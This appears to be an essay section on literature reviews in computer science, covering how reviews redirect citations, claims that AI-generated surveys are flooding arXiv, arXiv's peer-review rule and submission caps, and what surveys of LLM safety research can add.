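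Most reviewed articles lost citations, typically because later authors cited the review instead. Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research* (2021) reported an average loss of 38% for each review. That figure is really the median among articles that at least one review had cited. For an average article in the whole sample, most of which no review ever cited, the estimate is only 11%. "For each review" is also too strong, because the model counts reviews on a logarithmic scale. For the median article, after *r* reviews,

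citations = 0.617^(log₂(1 + *r*)) × the number expected without any review.

An article keeps about 62% of its citations after one review and about 38% after three. If each review took away 38%, only 23% would be left after three. But the model predicts that about 30% of reviewed articles gain citations, though few of them more than double their citations.

McMahan and McFarland studied how reviews change whole research areas by mapping which papers authors cited together in the seven years before and after each review. Before a review, the papers it covers tend to form tight clusters linked by a few papers. Afterwards, authors increasingly cite them alongside a handful of central papers, and less often alongside each other. Papers that were already prominent and linked several clusters are the most likely to become central. Readers get a simpler, better connected picture of the field, but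 lose sight of some specialised work. The average shift is modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation compared with similar groups of papers without such a review.

A newcomer who writes a review may be choosing the hubs with little experience, and can easily miss an older paper that specialists rely on or leave out a kind of attack that fits no category. But most newcomers probably won't have this much influence. McMahan and McFarland counted as reviews only articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite established experts. Many of the articles they used for comparison were reviews published elsewhere, so the effect they found comes partly from authority. They couldn't tell whether that authority came from the journals or the authors, but a newcomer's preprint usually has neither, so it will probably do less harm than a careless review by an expert, and also less good.

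### The charge that there are too many

In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025), Lin, Shan and colleagues argue that good surveys still matter but that researchers must stop uploading AI-generated ones in bulk. A DDoS attack makes a website unusable by flooding it with traffic, and they think these surveys are overwhelming researchers in a similar way. On arXiv, the server where most computer scientists post preprints, they found 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" in the title. The number grew every year, and faster from about 2022. They also saw more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, appear within about a month.

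The count is rough because a title search also picks up questionnaire surveys of programmers, studies of code review and original papers that propose a taxonomy, and it misses surveys with other titles. Lin and colleagues give the number of surveys rather than their share of all papers, and arXiv as a whole was growing at the time.

They blame AI mainly because scores from an AI-text detector rose after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They also ran two more detectors, and both showed faster growth after 2022. But both had already shown growth of more than a third between 2020 and 2022, when hardly anyone could have written a survey with a chatbot, so they must partly be picking up something else. False alarms may be especially common for reviews. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tried a method that estimates the share of AI text from the adjectives used. On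 papers from 2020 to 2022, it wrongly attributed 13.1% of reviews to AI, but only 1.9% of other papers.

Lin and colleagues' other evidence is that any two of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic shared 60–70% of their references on average. Honest surveys of one topic would share many references too. Suppose that a topic has *N* relevant papers and two people independently pick *n* of them at random. On average, the share of one list that also appears in the other is

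*n* / *N*.

If two surveys each cited 100 papers chosen at random from the same 150 relevant ones, they would share 67% of their references on average. With 300 relevant papers, they would share 33%. Real surveys would overlap even more, because authors don't choose at random and they all cite the famous papers.

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues do give a baseline. Surveys on similar topics shared under 40% of their references before 2022 and over 60% afterwards. That is better evidence, but it comes from a few papers per year, and the topics may also have changed. A two-year-old subject has fewer papers to choose from than a twenty-year-old one, so the example's drop from 300 relevant papers to 150 would produce much the same rise without any AI.

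Critics' best argument, which applies no matter who wrote the survey, is that another survey of a popular topic adds almost nothing and gives readers one more paper to sift through. If 20 people each save ten hours by using a survey, and 1,000 others find it in their search results and each spend three minutes deciding whether to read it, the survey saves 200 hours and takes up 50 hours of other people's time. But if good surveys of the topic already exist, a new one might save those 20 people only one more hour each, or 20 hours in total, and still take up the same 50 hours. What the author learned doesn't count as a benefit of publishing, because the author could have learned just as much without uploading the survey.

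### Surveys of LLM safety

LLM safety papers are spread over several arXiv categories, some of which have many reviews. In samples from 2020 to 2025, Elazar and Antoniak classed 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society as reviews, compared with 15.2% in Cryptography and Security, 9.4% in Computation and Language, and 2.4% in Computer Vision. They count position papers, which argue for an opinion, as reviews. They name safety as one of the topics with a high rate of reviews.

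Chu's survey and the one by Kim and colleagues both classify attacks on LLM agents and defences against them, but they suit different readers. Chu's documented search and the gap it revealed in the benchmarks are useful to someone looking for a project. A developer could use Kim and colleagues' design dimensions to see where a particular agent is vulnerable. Someone planning a third survey of agent security would have to find a use that neither of these serves.

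Dong and colleagues justified their 2024 survey by arguing that earlier ones covered only parts of conversation safety. Lin and colleagues expect a good survey to offer a new way of organising the field, critical analysis, open problems, and accurate and varied references. Dong and colleagues' survey does well on organisation and open problems, but less well on critical analysis. Its only table compares datasets, so readers can learn what kinds of attack and defence exist but not which work best.

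### arXiv's rule for computer science surveys

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv. 404 Media reported that arXiv made the change because it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, language models had made them easy to produce, and many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing policy, since moderators had previously accepted reviews at their discretion.

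arXiv published no figures on how many of these reviews came from AI, so Elazar and Antoniak made their own estimates. They used the adjective method, corrected for its false alarms, and Pangram, a commercial detector that flagged none of their papers from before ChatGPT.

| Estimated share of computer science papers written by AI | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, adjective method | 12.9% | 28.2% |
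| Other papers, adjective method | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

arXiv was therefore right that AI text is more common in reviews. But because arXiv has far more papers of other kinds, Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI wrote almost six times as many of those as reviews. They conclude that restricting reviews may miss most of the problem. That is true of the number of AI-written papers, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is sensible. Their main analysis uses titles and abstracts, and a good survey can have an abstract that its author polished with AI. They also didn't measure how much of the moderators' time reviews take up, or how many are worth reading.

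Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told Singh (2025) that moderators find such papers hard to handle. They used to judge most papers at a glance, partly by the writing and partly by knowing the authors. Language models can now produce fluent papers with no substance, so moderators have to read closely to spot them. Ginsparg said the surge came mainly from new submitters, some of whom were padding their CVs with empty surveys.

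The peer-review rule can hurt people early in their careers. An established researcher can wait for a survey to get through review because they have other papers, but a newcomer may have nothing else to show a potential supervisor. The old practice also favored established researchers, though. According to 404 Media, arXiv had accepted reviews when they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher. Requiring peer review at least gives an unknown author a way to qualify.

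Authors can still post a survey elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, gives Stanford authors an immediate DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. This doesn't help authors without a university affiliation, and colleagues who follow new papers on arXiv may not see the survey.

Dong and colleagues would have lost little under this rule. They posted their survey in February 2024 and it came out at NAACL in June, so they would have waited four months at most, and probably less, because conferences accept papers some time before publishing them. A rejection would have made the wait much longer. If each round of review takes four months, a share *a* of surveys gets in each time, and authors keep resubmitting, the average wait is

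4 / *a* months.

That is eight months if half get in and sixteen if a quarter do, a long time for a survey of LLM attacks. Lin and colleagues add that conferences typically don't welcome surveys, although NAACL published this one. They suggest creating dedicated venues and asking reviewers whether a survey offers new insights or a meaningful taxonomy. Ordinary peer review doesn't guarantee these qualities. Dong and colleagues call their survey systematic but don't describe a search, and NAACL still accepted it.

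arXiv's wider problem, the volume of submissions, has grown since the rule was announced. In September 2025, the month before the announcement, arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions, according to Singh. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that a year later the monthly figure was 40,363, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. These totals are weak evidence about the rule itself, which covers only a small part of what arXiv receives, but they help explain why arXiv has added restrictions that apply to everyone.

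arXiv has limited authors to two submissions a month since 1 October 2026. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count towards the limit, so a newcomer whose survey is rejected for lacking proof of peer review may lose half a month's allowance. Avasthi objects that arXiv is fitting the pace of science to the time its volunteers have. Total submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

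Under another of the new restrictions, reported by CERN Courier (2026) in July, authors can lose access to arXiv for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. This is a particular risk for surveys because they have long reference lists. If an AI tool invented one reference in a hundred, a survey with 150 unchecked references would have a 78% chance of containing at least one fake.

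### What a survey can add to an AI summary

Readers can now also ask a chatbot for an overview, which may suit their question better than any published survey. Lin and colleagues accept that a survey offering only the same general summary has limited value. Drawing partly on SurveyForge, a 2025 project on automated survey writing, they describe AI-written surveys as badly organised, short of original categories and prone to missing influential papers. The 2026 test with 102 articles gave more favourable results for accuracy, but not for insight. Models are improving quickly, so these weaknesses may not last. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, predicts a different problem: many papers that are correct but that nobody cares about.

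It is safer to add something that readers can't get by asking for a summary. One possibility is a taxonomy that the authors have tested. Few survey writers check whether anyone else would sort the papers the same way, and Chu, who sorted all 116 alone, couldn't. Elazar and Antoniak show how to do it on a simpler task. Two people independently labelled 200 papers as reviews or not, and the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

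κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The people who judged which papers were reviews agreed with a kappa of 0.85. If each person called half the papers reviews, chance agreement would be 50%, and this kappa would mean that they agreed on 92.5% of the papers. A survey author could ask a colleague to sort 50 papers using only the written definitions of the categories. Disagreements would show which definitions are unclear. In Dong and colleagues' scheme, for example, a second person might well put emulated disalignment with the inference-time attacks, because it runs at inference time.

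Survey authors can also re-run the experiments they compare. A table that copies attack success rates from 20 papers may mix several ways of scoring. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the scoring matters for eight attacks, using only 50 requests per model. A similar test in a survey could show which attacks still look strong when they all get the same scorer and the same number of tries. The survey would then be partly original work, and its authors could say which published results they trust and why.

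A maintained list is also useful, because surveys of LLM safety go out of date quickly. Lin and colleagues propose "Dynamic Live Surveys", in which an AI agent looks for new papers every day and drafts summaries, while experts correct them and revise the categories. The system would record every change and save citable versions at intervals. This would suit a subject like jailbreaking, where one continually updated survey could replace several that soon become outdated.

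Finding people to do the upkeep is difficult. Lin and colleagues suggest rewarding contributors with digital badges or co-authorship of the saved versions, but they haven't tested whether that would be enough. Kitchenham and colleagues found no independent group reusing someone else's map, so other researchers may not step in unprompted. A newcomer who moves on to another subject, as Dong did, would have to find a successor or leave readers with a list that goes out of date.
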